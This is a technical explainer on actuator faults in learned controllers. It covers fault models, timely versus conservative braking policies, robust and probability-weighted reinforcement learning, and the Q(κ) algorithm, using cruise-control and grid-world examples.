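# Actuator faults in learned controllers: training and verifying policies that act early and cautiously

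## Actuators, faults and learned controllers

An actuator is a device, such as a motor, brake, valve or thruster, that turns a command into a physical effect. Most automatic machines use actuators in a loop. Sensors measure the state of a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a chemical reactor. A controller compares the measurements with a goal and chooses a command. The actuators carry out the command, the system responds, and the loop repeats, often many times a second.

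An actuator fault occurs when an actuator does something other than what the controller commanded. The fault comes after the decision, so a brake can deliver half the commanded force, or none, even when the measurement is accurate and the command is correct. A sensor fault comes before the decision and causes the controller to compute a sensible command for a situation that does not exist. A bad decision is an error in the controller itself, made with accurate readings and working hardware.

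All three can lead to the same collision, but the remedies differ. As Jiang (2005) points out in *Fault-tolerant Control Systems*, engineers can fit several sensors and cross-check them, whereas actuators push on the system directly and are harder to back up. *Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues, 2010) lists hydraulic leaks, burned wiring, short circuits, a drop in supply voltage and foreign bodies in the mechanism as causes of actuator faults.

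A partial actuator fault can be enough to lose control of a system. Verhaegen and colleagues simulate a system that, left alone, drifts away from its target, faster the further it has gone. The controller pushes back in proportion to the error, with a gain of 1.5, and adds a term for the accumulated error. The system follows its target for twenty seconds. Then the actuator loses half its effect and the loop becomes unstable, although the controller's rule hasn't changed. The system obeys dx/dt = x + ku, where u is the command and k is the fraction of it that the actuator delivers, and the swings die out only if 1.5k is greater than 1. The fault cuts k from 1 to 0.5, which lowers 1.5k to 0.75, so every swing is larger than the last.

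### Learned controllers

In that example, an engineer wrote the rule. A learned controller gets its rule from training and is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The rule is called a policy, which *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) defines as a function that gives one action for each state of the system. After every action, the learner receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the network to increase the sum of rewards over time. Future rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, makes actions more probable if they led to better sums than expected, and limits how much each update can change the network.

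The usual mathematical frame for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the rewards. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything that matters. A half-broken brake matters, and the policy typically has no reading that reports it. (This will cause trouble later.)

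The designer's goals influence the policy only through the reward, and the policy learns only from what happens in the training environment. Bacci and Parker's environment model gives the next state when an action is "(successfully) taken", and they add a separate model of what happens when it is not. Ordinary training omits this second model, so the policy learns in an environment where every command is carried out.

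### Why perfect actuators use up the margin

Bacci (2021) trained cruise controllers to test a verification method in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham. The controlled car starts at 36 metres per second behind a car that holds 28, and ten times a second the controller either speeds up or slows down at 1 metre per second squared. The simpler of two reward functions gives 1 for every time step in which the gap is above zero, whether the gap is forty metres or forty centimetres.

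Suppose the gap is 50 metres. Braking from 36 to 28 m/s takes eight seconds and closes the gap by about 32 metres, so a policy that brakes at once ends up about 18 metres behind the car in front. A policy that first holds its speed for two seconds, by alternating the two commands, ends up about 2 metres behind. Neither policy collides and both receive the full reward, so training does not favour one over the other.

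When a braking command fails, the speed stays the same. At the start of the manoeuvre, each second without braking adds 8 metres to the stopping distance. The early policy can lose two seconds of braking and still avoid a collision, whereas three failed commands in a row, or 0.3 seconds without braking, are enough to make the late policy collide.

This reward alone neither favours nor penalises acting late. A reward that also counts time or efficiency does favour it, and Bacci notes that researchers have traditionally judged these agents on how quickly and efficiently they finish the task. Many algorithms try random actions during training, which discourages acting too late because a policy with no margin will sometimes crash. This protection is weak, because the designer normally turns the randomness off before deployment and because random errors in a command poorly represent a brake that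 has lost half its force.

An obvious repair is to write a margin into the reward, as Bacci's second reward function does. It gives 1 − 0.02(x − x*)² per step, where x is the gap to the car in front and x* is a set distance. If x* is 10 metres, as in one of the thesis's examples, a gap of 2 metres gives −0.28 per step, so the reward no longer favours following very closely. However, a gap of 50 metres gives −31, so the policy has a strong incentive to close the gap fast and brake hard at the end. This preserves the final distance but does not make the policy brake early. Bacci found no strong link between the choice of reward and whether the finished controller could be proved safe, but those controllers had working actuators, so the finding does not settle how much the second reward would help against a fault.

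In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) simulated a floating robot with eight thrusters that has to reach a point and hold its position there. With four thrusters faulty, a policy trained without faults succeeded in 4.8% of episodes, and their own policy, trained with faults, succeeded in 70.2%. (The paper defines the weaker policy as trained without faults, though one sentence in the results implies the opposite.) Exposure to faults may not explain the whole gap, because the better policy was also trained with a value estimator that received the true state of every thruster. The experiment is evidence that fault-free training leaves a policy unprepared for faults, but not specifically that it makes the policy act too late, because the task has no point by which the robot must brake.

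### Timely action and conservative action

In the thesis's introduction, Bacci writes that controllers with unreliable actuators should account for malfunctions "by preferring a timely and conservative policy". Being timely and being conservative are different requirements, though they are easy to confuse.

An action is timely if it comes early enough that the controller can still achieve its goal when some commands fail. Suppose a controller has to shut a valve before a tank overflows. One successful command is enough, and each command fails independently with probability 0.1. If the controller sends its first command at the last possible step, the tank overflows one time in ten. If it starts two steps earlier, it can send three commands, and the tank overflows only if all three fail, which happens one time in a thousand. This calculation assumes an intermittent fault, which affects only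 some commands. If the valve has seized open, repeating the command does not help, though starting early may leave time to switch off the pump.

An action is conservative if it gives up some performance to keep a larger margin from unsafe states, which are states of the whole system that it must avoid, such as an overflow or a collision. Keeping the same tank at 70% full instead of 95% is conservative. It gives up a quarter of the tank's capacity every day, whether or not the valve ever fails, but it provides some protection even if the valve closes slowly or only partway.

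Often one action is both early and cautious. Braking at 50 metres in the cruise example leaves time for failed commands and also leaves a wide gap at the end. But a driver who moves into the exit lane two kilometres early acts in good time without keeping any more distance from the other cars. The cruise controller that aims for a 10-metre gap and brakes at the last moment keeps its distance but leaves no time for failed commands. A designer who rewards only one of these properties should not expect to get the other as well.

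### Fault tolerance before learning

These problems predate neural networks. Jiang observed in 2005 that a conventional control design may perform excellently in normal operation but "fail terribly" after a minor malfunction, because its specification did not cover component failures.

Every remedy relies on redundancy, which means capability beyond what normal operation needs. One form is duplicate hardware, such as the three or four parallel actuators often used in aircraft flight controls. Verhaegen and colleagues write that the price, size and mass of actuators often rule out duplicating them. A cheaper form uses overlap between different devices. *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control* (Stolte, 2021) surveyed 172 publications on road vehicles, where drive, brakes and steering all affect the vehicle's path, so the healthy ones can partly make up for a faulty one. Stolte's motive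 is automated driving at the levels where no human driver stands by as a fallback. Without either form of redundancy, a better policy can help only by avoiding, before a fault happens, situations where one would be dangerous.

Control engineers have two main ways to use available redundancy. One is passive fault tolerance, in which a single fixed controller is designed to cope with all the expected faults, with no guarantees for any others. It needs no diagnosis, and its simplicity makes it easier to build reliably. However, Jiang notes that a controller that has to keep the system stable under every expected fault must be conservative, so it performs less well even when nothing is broken. Verhaegen and colleagues are more critical. They argue that the method usually handles only a restricted set of faults, often those with small effects, and that it makes little sense to degrade normal operation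 much for the sake of rare events.

Active fault tolerance means detecting or estimating the fault during operation and changing the control to suit it. One component diagnoses the fault, and another selects a controller prepared in advance for that fault or computes a new one. The method sacrifices little performance in normal operation and can in principle deal with faults that nobody foresaw, but it needs time. Just after a fault, the measurements usually do not contain enough information to identify it, and the system keeps moving while more are collected. In the crash of American Airlines flight 191 in 1979, according to the analysis that Jiang cites, the pilot had about 15 seconds in which the right reaction could have saved the aircraft. Two years earlier, on Delta flight 1080, an elevator jammed at 19 degrees without any indication to the pilot, who worked out how to fly with the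 remaining controls and landed safely. Quadcopters leave even less time. *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) treats the delay in switching controllers as itself a possible cause of failure, and proposes a passive controller as a "Plan B" in case the diagnosis is late or wrong. Combining active and passive methods in this way is called hybrid fault tolerance, and Jiang described the motive for it in 2005.

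Diagnosis is a second reason to act early. It is hard to tell what condition a brake is in before the controller has used it. If the controller first brakes gently and with distance to spare, it (or a separate diagnostic component) can compare the expected deceleration with the actual one while there is still time to respond to a difference.

### Four responses

Research on learned controllers has kept this vocabulary. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026), a study of robot hands, sorts the field into active, passive and hybrid methods, and describes reinforcement learning as attractive because it can adapt a policy without an exact analytical model of the fault. The designer still has to know something about faults, and how much and what kind of knowledge is needed depends on how the controller responds to them.

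One response is to weight faults by their probability, including each in training as often as it is likely to occur. The policy then learns whatever balance of speed and margin gives the best average result. This requires a fault model that specifies which faults can happen and how often. The rates of rare faults are hard to estimate, and an error in them shifts the balance without any visible sign.

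A designer who does not trust the fault probabilities can instead train the policy against an adversary that picks the most damaging fault from an allowed set. This method needs no probabilities, but the policy depends heavily on the limits of the set. If the set is too narrow, the policy is unprepared for faults outside it, and if it is too wide, the policy may be too cautious to be useful. Both this method and the probabilistic one normally produce a single fixed policy, so they belong to the passive tradition.

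Learned controllers that detect a fault and adapt to it follow the active tradition of fault-tolerant control. *FT-WBC* (2026), for example, trains an estimator that uses a legged robot's recent motion to predict the probability that each of its twelve leg joints is faulty. The designer needs labelled simulated faults to train the estimator, and has to know that a real fault will be recognisable in the measurements soon enough for the controller to adapt.

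The last response is to leave the policy unchanged and use a separate tool to prove or enforce safety. Before deployment, a verifier can compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, as Bacci and Parker do. During operation, a shield can block or replace commands that are too dangerous according to a model of the system. Either way, the designer needs a precise definition of the unsafe states and a model of the physical system, including its faults, accurate enough to support the guarantee.

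## How a fault is written into the model

A simulator or a safety proof can include a fault only after someone has written it as a rule that turns the commanded action into the action the actuator delivers. Call the command u and the delivered action u′. A healthy actuator gives u′ = u, and one short formula covers several common faults:

u′ = k·u + d

Here k is a gain and d is an offset. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) applies this formula to the steering gear of a drone. With k = 1 and a fixed d, the gear follows its commands but is always off by the same amount. With k between 0 and 1 and no offset, it is damaged and delivers only part of each command. With k = 0, it doesn't respond to commands, and is either stuck (d is fixed) or loose (d varies).

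### Weak, stuck and runaway actuators

Loss of effectiveness is the case u′ = k·u, with k from 0 to 1. In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) apply this fault to one leg of a simulated four-legged robot at the start of each training episode, with a random k that stays fixed until the episode ends. Papers differ on whether 0 or 1 means a healthy actuator. In *Fault Detection and Tolerant Control for Aero2 2D0F Two-rotor Helicopter* (2024), the fault parameter is 0 for a healthy motor and 1 for a dead one, so a value of 0.3 means that 70% of the effect remains.

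The same k can also represent physically different faults, depending on what the command specifies. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives every joint of a robot its own k. If the command is a torque, k = 0 leaves the joint without drive. For robots whose command is a target position, the paper uses k to scale the distance between the target and a default pose. With k = 0 the target becomes the default pose, so the joint no longer responds to the command, but its own position control still pulls it to that pose without any loss of strength.

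For an actuator stuck at a value, Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use two numbers, a flag b that is 0 or 1 and a level λ between −1 and 1:

u′ = (1 − b)·u + b·λ·u_max

where u_max is the largest possible deflection. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) gives the same kind of switch between the command and a failed value as a widely used model. Setting λ to 1 or −1 gives a runaway, in which the actuator goes to full output and stays there.

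Sometimes the healthy model lacks the physics needed to represent a fault. On Marquis and Farhood's aircraft, one command moves both ailerons (the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft), so a single angle normally describes them. To jam only one, Marquis and Farhood had to give each aileron its own angle and add a term for how unequal angles pitch the nose. Locked robot joints raise a similar problem. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) locks the joint itself in the simulator instead of blanking its command, so that the locked link still affects the rest of the arm. It also simulates added friction, added damping and a restricted range of movement. No constant k and d can express these faults, because their effects depend on the joint's motion or position.

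### Dropped, sticky, random and late commands

Other faults affect individual commands. A dropped command has no effect, and the simplest formula is u′ = 0 with probability p and u′ = u otherwise. *Simultaneous Estimation of State and Packet-Loss Occurrences in Networked Control Systems* (2020) calls this the zero strategy. Much of the mathematics of dropped commands comes from networked control, where a radio link loses the command before it reaches the actuator. This loss can have the same effect on the controlled system as a broken motor.

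"Sticky action" has two meanings. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced the term for a collection of Atari games. In its definition, with probability ς the game repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. If the player keeps sending the new action, it takes effect n steps late with probability ςⁿ(1 − ς). (The paper swaps ς and 1 − ς in this formula.) For ς = 0.25, the new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time and one step late 19% of the time. Bacci and Parker cite this paper but define a sticky action as one that executes twice.

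The Atari version was designed to defeat programs that memorise a winning sequence of moves, without making the games harder for other programs. It was not meant to represent broken hardware. In the game Asterix, setting ς = 0.25 cut the score of a program that relies on determinism from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, a standard learning algorithm, fell from 3,501 to 3,123. A policy that copes with sticky actions therefore shows that it reacts to what it observes, which is a much weaker achievement than coping with a failed motor.

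In a random-action fault, the system has a small probability of replacing the command with an action drawn uniformly from all permitted actions. This can be harsher than stickiness, because the replacement may be the one action that is dangerous at that moment, such as a step off a ledge.

With a delay of n steps, u′(t) = u(t − n). *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* uses the game Q*bert to explain how a random delay differs from a sticky action. A player heading for the edge of a pyramid can send a "do nothing" command before reaching it. With sticky actions, that command will probably take effect in time, but with a delay, the old movement continues until the delay has passed, whatever the player sends in the meantime.

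### A probability for every command

None of these formulas specifies when a fault occurs. Bacci and Parker's answer is a fault function:

f : A → Dist(A*)

A is the set of actions, A* is the set of all finite sequences of actions, including the empty sequence ε, and Dist means a probability distribution. For each commanded action, f gives the sequences that may be executed and their probabilities. If a command a fails with probability p, then f(a)(ε) = p and f(a)(a) = 1 − p. If it instead sticks with probability p, then f(a)(aa) = p and f(a)(a) = 1 − p.

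To get from f to the behaviour of the whole system, Bacci and Parker use the environment function E(s, a), which gives the state one time step after action a in state s. They extend it to sequences. The empty sequence changes nothing, so E(s, ε) = s, and a longer sequence applies its actions in turn, so E(s, aa) = E(E(s, a), a). The policy π picks the action π(s), and the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum of f(π(s))(w) over all sequences w for which E(s, w) = s′. If the policy picks a, the two examples become:

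- dropped command: the system stays in s with probability p and moves to E(s, a) with probability 1 − p
- sticky command: the system moves to E(E(s, a), a) with probability p and to E(s, a) with probability 1 − p

E is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from f. This makes the model easy to compute with, but the rule for dropped commands is wrong for anything already moving.

In the cruise-control example, the car is 50 metres behind the car in front and driving at 36 metres per second, while the other car is driving at 28. A successful braking command lasts 0.1 seconds and leads to a gap of 49.2 metres and a speed of 35.9. If the command is dropped, the formula leaves the system in state s, with the gap still at 50 metres and the speed still at 36, as if no time had passed for either car. A real car would keep its speed and close the gap by 0.8 metres during those 0.1 seconds.

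Because the policy and the environment are both deterministic, each step in this model either advances the system along its fault-free path or, if a command is dropped, leaves it where it was. The system therefore reaches only states that it would also have reached without faults. Any policy that is safe with perfect brakes is also safe in this model at every value of p, and a policy that brakes at the last moment looks as good as one that brakes at once.

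The fix is to add a "do nothing" action, n, to the set A and have the fault produce n. For the car, n means coasting at constant speed. The policy can't choose n, but f can replace a command with it, with f(brake)(n) = p and f(brake)(brake) = 1 − p. A dropped command now leads to E(s, n), with a gap of 49.2 metres and a speed of 36.

In the repaired model with p = 0.1, the late policy usually collides and the early policy almost never does. The car needs eighty successful braking commands to match the speed of the car in front, and about nine more will fail along the way. Each failure delays braking by 0.1 seconds, during which the gap closes at about 4 metres per second on average, so the failures use up about 3.6 metres in total. That is more than the 2 metres the late policy had to spare, but well within the early policy's 18.

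Bacci and Parker's experiments used only sticky actions, where each action executes twice with probability 0.2, so the rule for dropped commands did not affect their results. Their sticky actions have the opposite timing problem, because E(s, aa) fits two steps of motion into one time step. If the braking command sticks, the gap falls to about 48.4 metres while the model's clock advances only 0.1 seconds.

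### What "do nothing" means

Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* that a real actuator needs an input at every time step, even when no command arrives. The designer therefore has to choose what that input will be. *An analytical framework for analysis and design of networked control systems* (2015) lists three choices: apply zero, repeat the previous input or apply an estimate of the missing one. In a car, applying zero means coasting, while repeating the previous input keeps the car braking or accelerating, depending on the last command.

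When a command is lost, neither applying zero input nor repeating the last input is always better. *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* (Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola, 2019) cites an earlier comparison in which zero input gave the lower cost when losses were frequent or when the cost function put little weight on control effort.

The function f also cannot express repetition, because its only input is the present command and a repeat depends on the action before it. To make the system Markovian again, the designer has to add the last executed action to the state. The Atari version of sticky actions needs the same addition, and a delay of n steps requires adding the n commands still waiting to be executed.

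Akbarzadeh and colleagues go further and send a packet of h planned inputs every time. A buffer beside the actuator stores the latest packet and releases the next planned input whenever a new packet fails to arrive. If the losses continue until the plan runs out, the buffer repeats its last entry. Their model includes the buffer's contents in the system's state, for the same reason.

### Faults that last

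In Bacci and Parker's model, f makes an independent draw at every step, so a command that has just failed is no more likely to fail next time. This suits an intermittent fault but not a permanent one, such as the seized valve or a severed brake cable, where the command fails every time.

Real losses can also come in bursts. *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation* (2025) compares controllers for a rotary arm that receives its commands over an unreliable radio link. The controller designed for independent losses had the lowest average cost over 99.95% of the samples, but the remaining 0.05% contained sixteen consecutive errors. An average over ordinary operation can thus favour the independence assumption while leaving out the most important event.

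A permanent fault needs one more entry in the state, the condition of the actuator. For a single brake, replace the state s by a pair (s, c), where c is either "working" or "broken". Let q be the probability that a working brake breaks in a given step, and r the probability that a broken one recovers. When the policy commands braking, the transitions are:

- from (s, working): to (E(s, brake), working) with probability 1 − q, and to (E(s, n), broken) with probability q
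- from (s, broken): to (E(s, n), broken) with probability 1 − r, and to (E(s, brake), working) with probability r

When the policy commands anything else, c changes with the same probabilities and the car carries out the command normally. Setting r = 0 makes the fault permanent. Setting q = p and r = 1 − p makes the draws independent again, because the brake then fails with probability p whatever it did before. Values of r between 0 and 1 − p produce bursts that last 1/r steps on average.

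Suppose the chance of a permanent fault at each command is q = 0.001. Over eighty braking commands, the chance of a permanent fault is about 7.7%, the same as the chance of at least one dropped command when drops are independent with p = 0.001. But a single dropped command reduces the margin by at most 0.8 metres, whereas a permanent fault removes all remaining braking. A 2-metre margin can therefore be sufficient under the independent-drop model but not under the permanent-fault model, even though faults are equally likely in both.

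When a brake has lost only part of its force, c becomes a constant k, and each braking step lowers the speed by 0.1k metres per second. *Fault Detection and Tolerant Control for Aero2 2D0F Two-rotor Helicopter* models faults in two motors this way and estimates the fault parameters together with the rest of the state.

The enlarged state space grows quickly with the number of actuators. Zhang and colleagues test five levels of k, from fully healthy to disabled. A walking robot with six joints then has 15,625 combinations, of which they test the 1,545 with at most three weak joints. Twelve joints would give more than 244 million. The enlarged model also needs values for q and r. Unless q varies with the commands, the model leaves out faults that depend on use, such as a motor that overheats because the policy works it hard.

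### A condition that the controller cannot see

A model can include c without the policy being able to observe it. In Khoshnazar and colleagues' formulation, a persistent fault changes the transition probabilities, and the policy receives no signal of the change. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller sees only part of the state.

Whether a fault is hidden from the controller depends on the sensors as much as on the fault. Marquis and Farhood assume that the controller knows which surface is stuck and at what angle, for instance from encoders that measure the actuators' positions. The controller can then treat the actuator's condition as another sensor reading. Okamoto and colleagues assume that the robot cannot recognise its own damage, and train one policy to walk regardless. Zhang and colleagues' controller has no reading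 of k either, but estimates it for each joint from the last ten observations and actions.

A history is useful because one observation rarely shows whether an actuator has failed. Suppose that 1% of brakes are dead and that a working brake drops one command in ten. If the first braking command has no effect, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the brake is dead from 1% to about 9%. A second failure raises it to 50%, and a third to 91%. In the cruise example, those three tests use up about 2.4 metres of gap, which the late policy does not have.

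In principle, the controller can treat this changing probability, called a belief, as part of its state, which makes the problem fully observable again. However, calculating the belief requires the 1% and the one in ten, so the designer still has to know how often faults occur, even when the condition is hidden.

### A set of faults without probabilities

A designer who lacks these numbers can state only which faults are possible. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a survey, write the resulting aim as a maximum of a minimum:

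max over π, min over U in F, of J(π, U)

F is the set of possible faults, and J(π, U) is the expected sum of rewards for policy π under fault U. The best policy is the one with the highest J under whichever fault in F is worst for it.

For the cruise car, let F contain every permanent loss of braking force down to some lowest fraction k of full force. The car closes 32 metres while braking at full force, and 32/k metres at a fraction k. The early policy has 50 metres available and avoids a collision if k is above 0.64. The late policy starts braking at 34 metres and needs k above 0.94. If the designer sets the lower limit at 0.5, the car needs 64 metres and no policy can avoid the collision, so the worst case no longer distinguishes a good policy from a bad one.

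The set must also specify how long a fault lasts. According to Xu and colleagues, the max-min problem is intractable (NP-hard) for general sets, so researchers often assume rectangularity, which means that the worst case can be chosen separately for every state and action. Under this assumption, a jammed rudder can be stuck left in one state and right in the next, whichever is worse. A real jammed rudder does not switch sides like this, so a policy prepared for it will be more cautious than necessary. Some researchers have proposed sets that link the choices in different states to reduce this excess caution.

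A designer may not know the exact probability of a fault but may know a range, for example that a brake drops between 5% and 20% of its commands. Distributionally robust methods take the worst case over a set of probability distributions instead of a set of faults, and Xu and colleagues report that they tend to produce less conservative policies. An interval Markov decision process also gives each transition a range of probabilities. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses this model for verification, but its ranges describe how a randomised policy's actions differ across a group of similar states, not how hardware behaves. The paper leaves out the fault function, though Bacci and Parker write that the model could easily include it.

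The table lists each fault type in its simplest form. The last column is for a controller that can measure how the system moves but has no sensor on the actuator.

| Fault type | Formula | Does it last? | Can the controller observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of effectiveness | u′ = k·u, with k from 0 to 1 | Usually; many models fix k for a whole episode | Not directly; the response is weaker than expected |
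| Stuck at a value | u′ = c, whatever the command | Yes, unless the jam frees itself | Not directly; the response does not change with the command |
| Runaway to full output | u′ = u_max or −u_max | Yes, unless something cuts the power | Not directly; there is strong movement without a command |
| Dropped command | u′ = 0 with probability p, otherwise u | One step, or several in a burst | Only afterwards, when the expected response is missing |
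| Sticky action (repeat of the old action) | u′(t) = u′(t − 1) with probability ς, otherwise u(t) | One step, sometimes more | Only afterwards, and only if the new command differed from the old one |
| Sticky action (executed twice) | aa with probability p, otherwise a | One step | Only afterwards, as twice the expected change |
| Random action | u′ drawn uniformly from A with probability ς, otherwise u | One step | Only afterwards, as a response to a different command |
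| Delay | u′(t) = u(t − n) | Yes if n is fixed; a random delay varies | Not directly; the response lags behind the command |

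## Training against the probability of a fault

A designer who knows how often a fault occurs can calculate how early to act. Suppose a car needs three effective braking steps to stop before an obstacle, and each brake command fails independently with probability 0.2. The car coasts during a failed step. Once the car starts braking, it keeps sending the command until it has stopped or run out of steps, so the only decision is when to start. The penalty for a crash is 1,000. Starting with three steps left carries no penalty for lost time, and each earlier step adds 50.

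The car stops in time if at least three of its commands work. With three steps left, all three have to work, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512. With four steps left, one failure is harmless, and the probability rises to 0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.819.

| Steps left at the start | Probability of stopping in time | Expected cost of a crash | Cost of braking early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 488 | 0 | 488 |
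| 4 | 0.819 | 181 | 50 | 231 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 58 | 100 | 158 |
| 6 | 0.983 | 17 | 150 | 167 |

The car should start braking with five steps left. If the brakes were perfect, it should start with three, because braking earlier would not prevent any crashes. The controller gets no bonus for safety, so the two extra steps come entirely from the probability of a fault and the penalty for a crash.

By the same arithmetic, the car shouldn't start even earlier. A sixth step changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other five commands work and the additional command also works, which has probability 0.0512 × 0.8 = 0.041. It therefore avoids an average penalty of 41 but adds one of 50. Going from four steps to five avoids an average penalty of 123 and adds the same 50.

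The strongest argument for weighting faults by their probability is that the margin adjusts automatically. A fixed rule such as "brake two steps early" happens to be right here, but the best time to start braking would be with four steps left if the fault probability were 0.05, and with six left if it were 0.3. Weighting also addresses the complaint by Verhaegen and colleagues that passive fault tolerance degrades normal operation for the sake of rare events, since a rare fault barely changes the average unless its penalty is very large. It needs no special algorithm, because an MDP with a fault of known probability added to it is still an MDP, and standard reinforcement learning already maximises expected reward.

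### How trial and error finds the margin

Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the sum of future rewards if the controller takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. After every step, the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one that includes one step of real experience. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the newer one.

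At the last moment of the braking example, the car needs one more effective command and has one step left. The estimate for braking starts at 0, with α = 0.1. The command fails, the car crashes, and a reward of −1,000 lowers the estimate to −100. On the next attempt the brake works, and the estimate rises to −90. After many attempts it settles around −200, which is the fault probability of 0.2 times the reward of −1,000. The update rule doesn't include the fault probability, so the estimate reflects it only through how often the command fails.

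The maximum then propagates these values to earlier states. Without discounting, braking with five steps left is worth −158 and waiting −231, so the policy brakes. With six steps left, braking is worth −167 and waiting −158, so the policy waits.

All of this depends on commands failing during training. If the simulated brakes are perfect, Q-learning finds the policy that starts braking with three steps left. While it learns, the controller usually follows an ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Q-learning ignores these random actions because its update assumes that the controller will take the best next action. The Sarsa algorithm instead uses the value of the action that the controller actually takes next, even if it is random.

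Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, compare Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid with a cliff along one side. The agent walks from one end of the cliff to the other. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε = 0.1, Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, where random actions occasionally send the agent over. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

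With four possible moves, each square along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of a random step into the cliff, which is an expected penalty of 2.5 per square. Walking one row higher adds only two moves to the whole trip, so Sarsa learns to keep a margin from the edge. Its exploration has the same effect as the random-action fault described earlier.

However, if the designer gradually reduces ε to zero during training, both algorithms end up taking the path along the edge. Keeping ε at 0.1 throughout training and switching it off only at deployment preserves the safer path, but ε then acts as a fault probability, even though the designer chose its value to suit learning and didn't estimate it from the hardware.

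### A separate weight for losing control

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning robust policies when losing control*, give the fault a weight of its own, κ. They had power grids in mind, where a hacker, an earthquake or a mechanical defect can take a controller out of action. Their method assumes that at the next step the controller is in charge with probability 1 − κ, and that otherwise something else chooses the action. If that something always chooses the worst action, the value of the next state for a single controller is:

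V(s′) = (1 − κ) max Q(s′, a) + κ min Q(s′, a)

This replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update, and the result is called Q(κ). With κ = 0 it is ordinary Q-learning.

Because of the minimum, the model combines a probability of losing control with a worst case for what happens then. If the car can only brake or coast, the worst action while braking is to coast, so a loss of control is the same as a dropped command. If the car can also accelerate, the worst action is to accelerate, and κ = 0.2 describes a brake pedal that works as a throttle one time in five. The general version of the method accepts any substitute for the worst action. For a dropped brake command, the last term would be κ·Q(s′, coast).

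Q(κ) can prepare for a fault that never occurs in training. It learns what bad actions lead to by trying them, and its formula then sets how much weight those outcomes get. This is an advantage when faults are rare. If one command in a thousand fails, a learner that relies on experiencing faults gets few examples, and most of those faults will happen where they do no harm.

The 2018 experiments used a ten-by-ten grid with puddles. Two cooperating agents move one marker from the top left corner to the bottom right. One of them can move it right and the other can move it down, so together they can also move it diagonally. Each step gives −1, and a puddle gives −1,000 and ends the episode. At most one agent loses control at a time, each with probability κ/2. The learned path became longer as κ rose:

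| κ | Length of the learned path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 16 |

Half of the total increase occurs by κ = 0.01, which makes sense given the rewards. If a loss of control by one particular agent would send the marker into a puddle, the expected penalty at κ = 0.01 is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, equal to the penalty for five extra moves. Once the path avoids most of the dangerous squares, raising κ further changes little.

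The caution is also selective. The learned paths avoid the left side of puddles but run close to the right side, because the marker can't move left or up and a puddle it has already passed is harmless. A rule to keep two squares away from every puddle would waste moves on the right side.

Klima and colleagues compared Q(κ) with Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa that averages over the possible next actions instead of using one sample. They trained each method for 50,000 episodes and tested it for another 50,000 in which an adversary sometimes took over one agent. Q(κ) collected the most reward at attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.9. However, it had the advantage of using the attack probability, while the other methods had no information about attacks. The results show that knowing the fault rate is useful, but they are weaker evidence that Q(κ)'s update is the best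 way to use that knowledge.

They also tested Q(κ) at attack probabilities that differed from κ. When trained with κ = 0.01, it outperformed the other methods up to an attack probability of 0.05, five times the value used in training. When trained with κ = 0.1, it outperformed them at 0.1 and 0.2. The policy can apparently still work well when the estimate is wrong by a moderate factor.

The braking example suggests the same, and also that the direction of the error matters. Suppose the true fault probability is 0.2. A designer who believes it is 0.3 starts with six steps left and incurs a penalty of 167 instead of 158, while one who believes it is 0.05 starts with four left and incurs 231. Too much caution therefore adds 9 to the penalty, compared with 73 for too little, although different penalties for the individual outcomes could reverse this.

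### What the convergence proof covers

*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, a follow-up by Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), proves that for any fixed κ, Q(κ) converges to the values that are optimal under the assumed loss of control. (Temporal difference learning is the family of methods that includes Q-learning and Sarsa.) If κ shrinks to zero during learning, Q(κ) converges to the ordinary optimal values instead.

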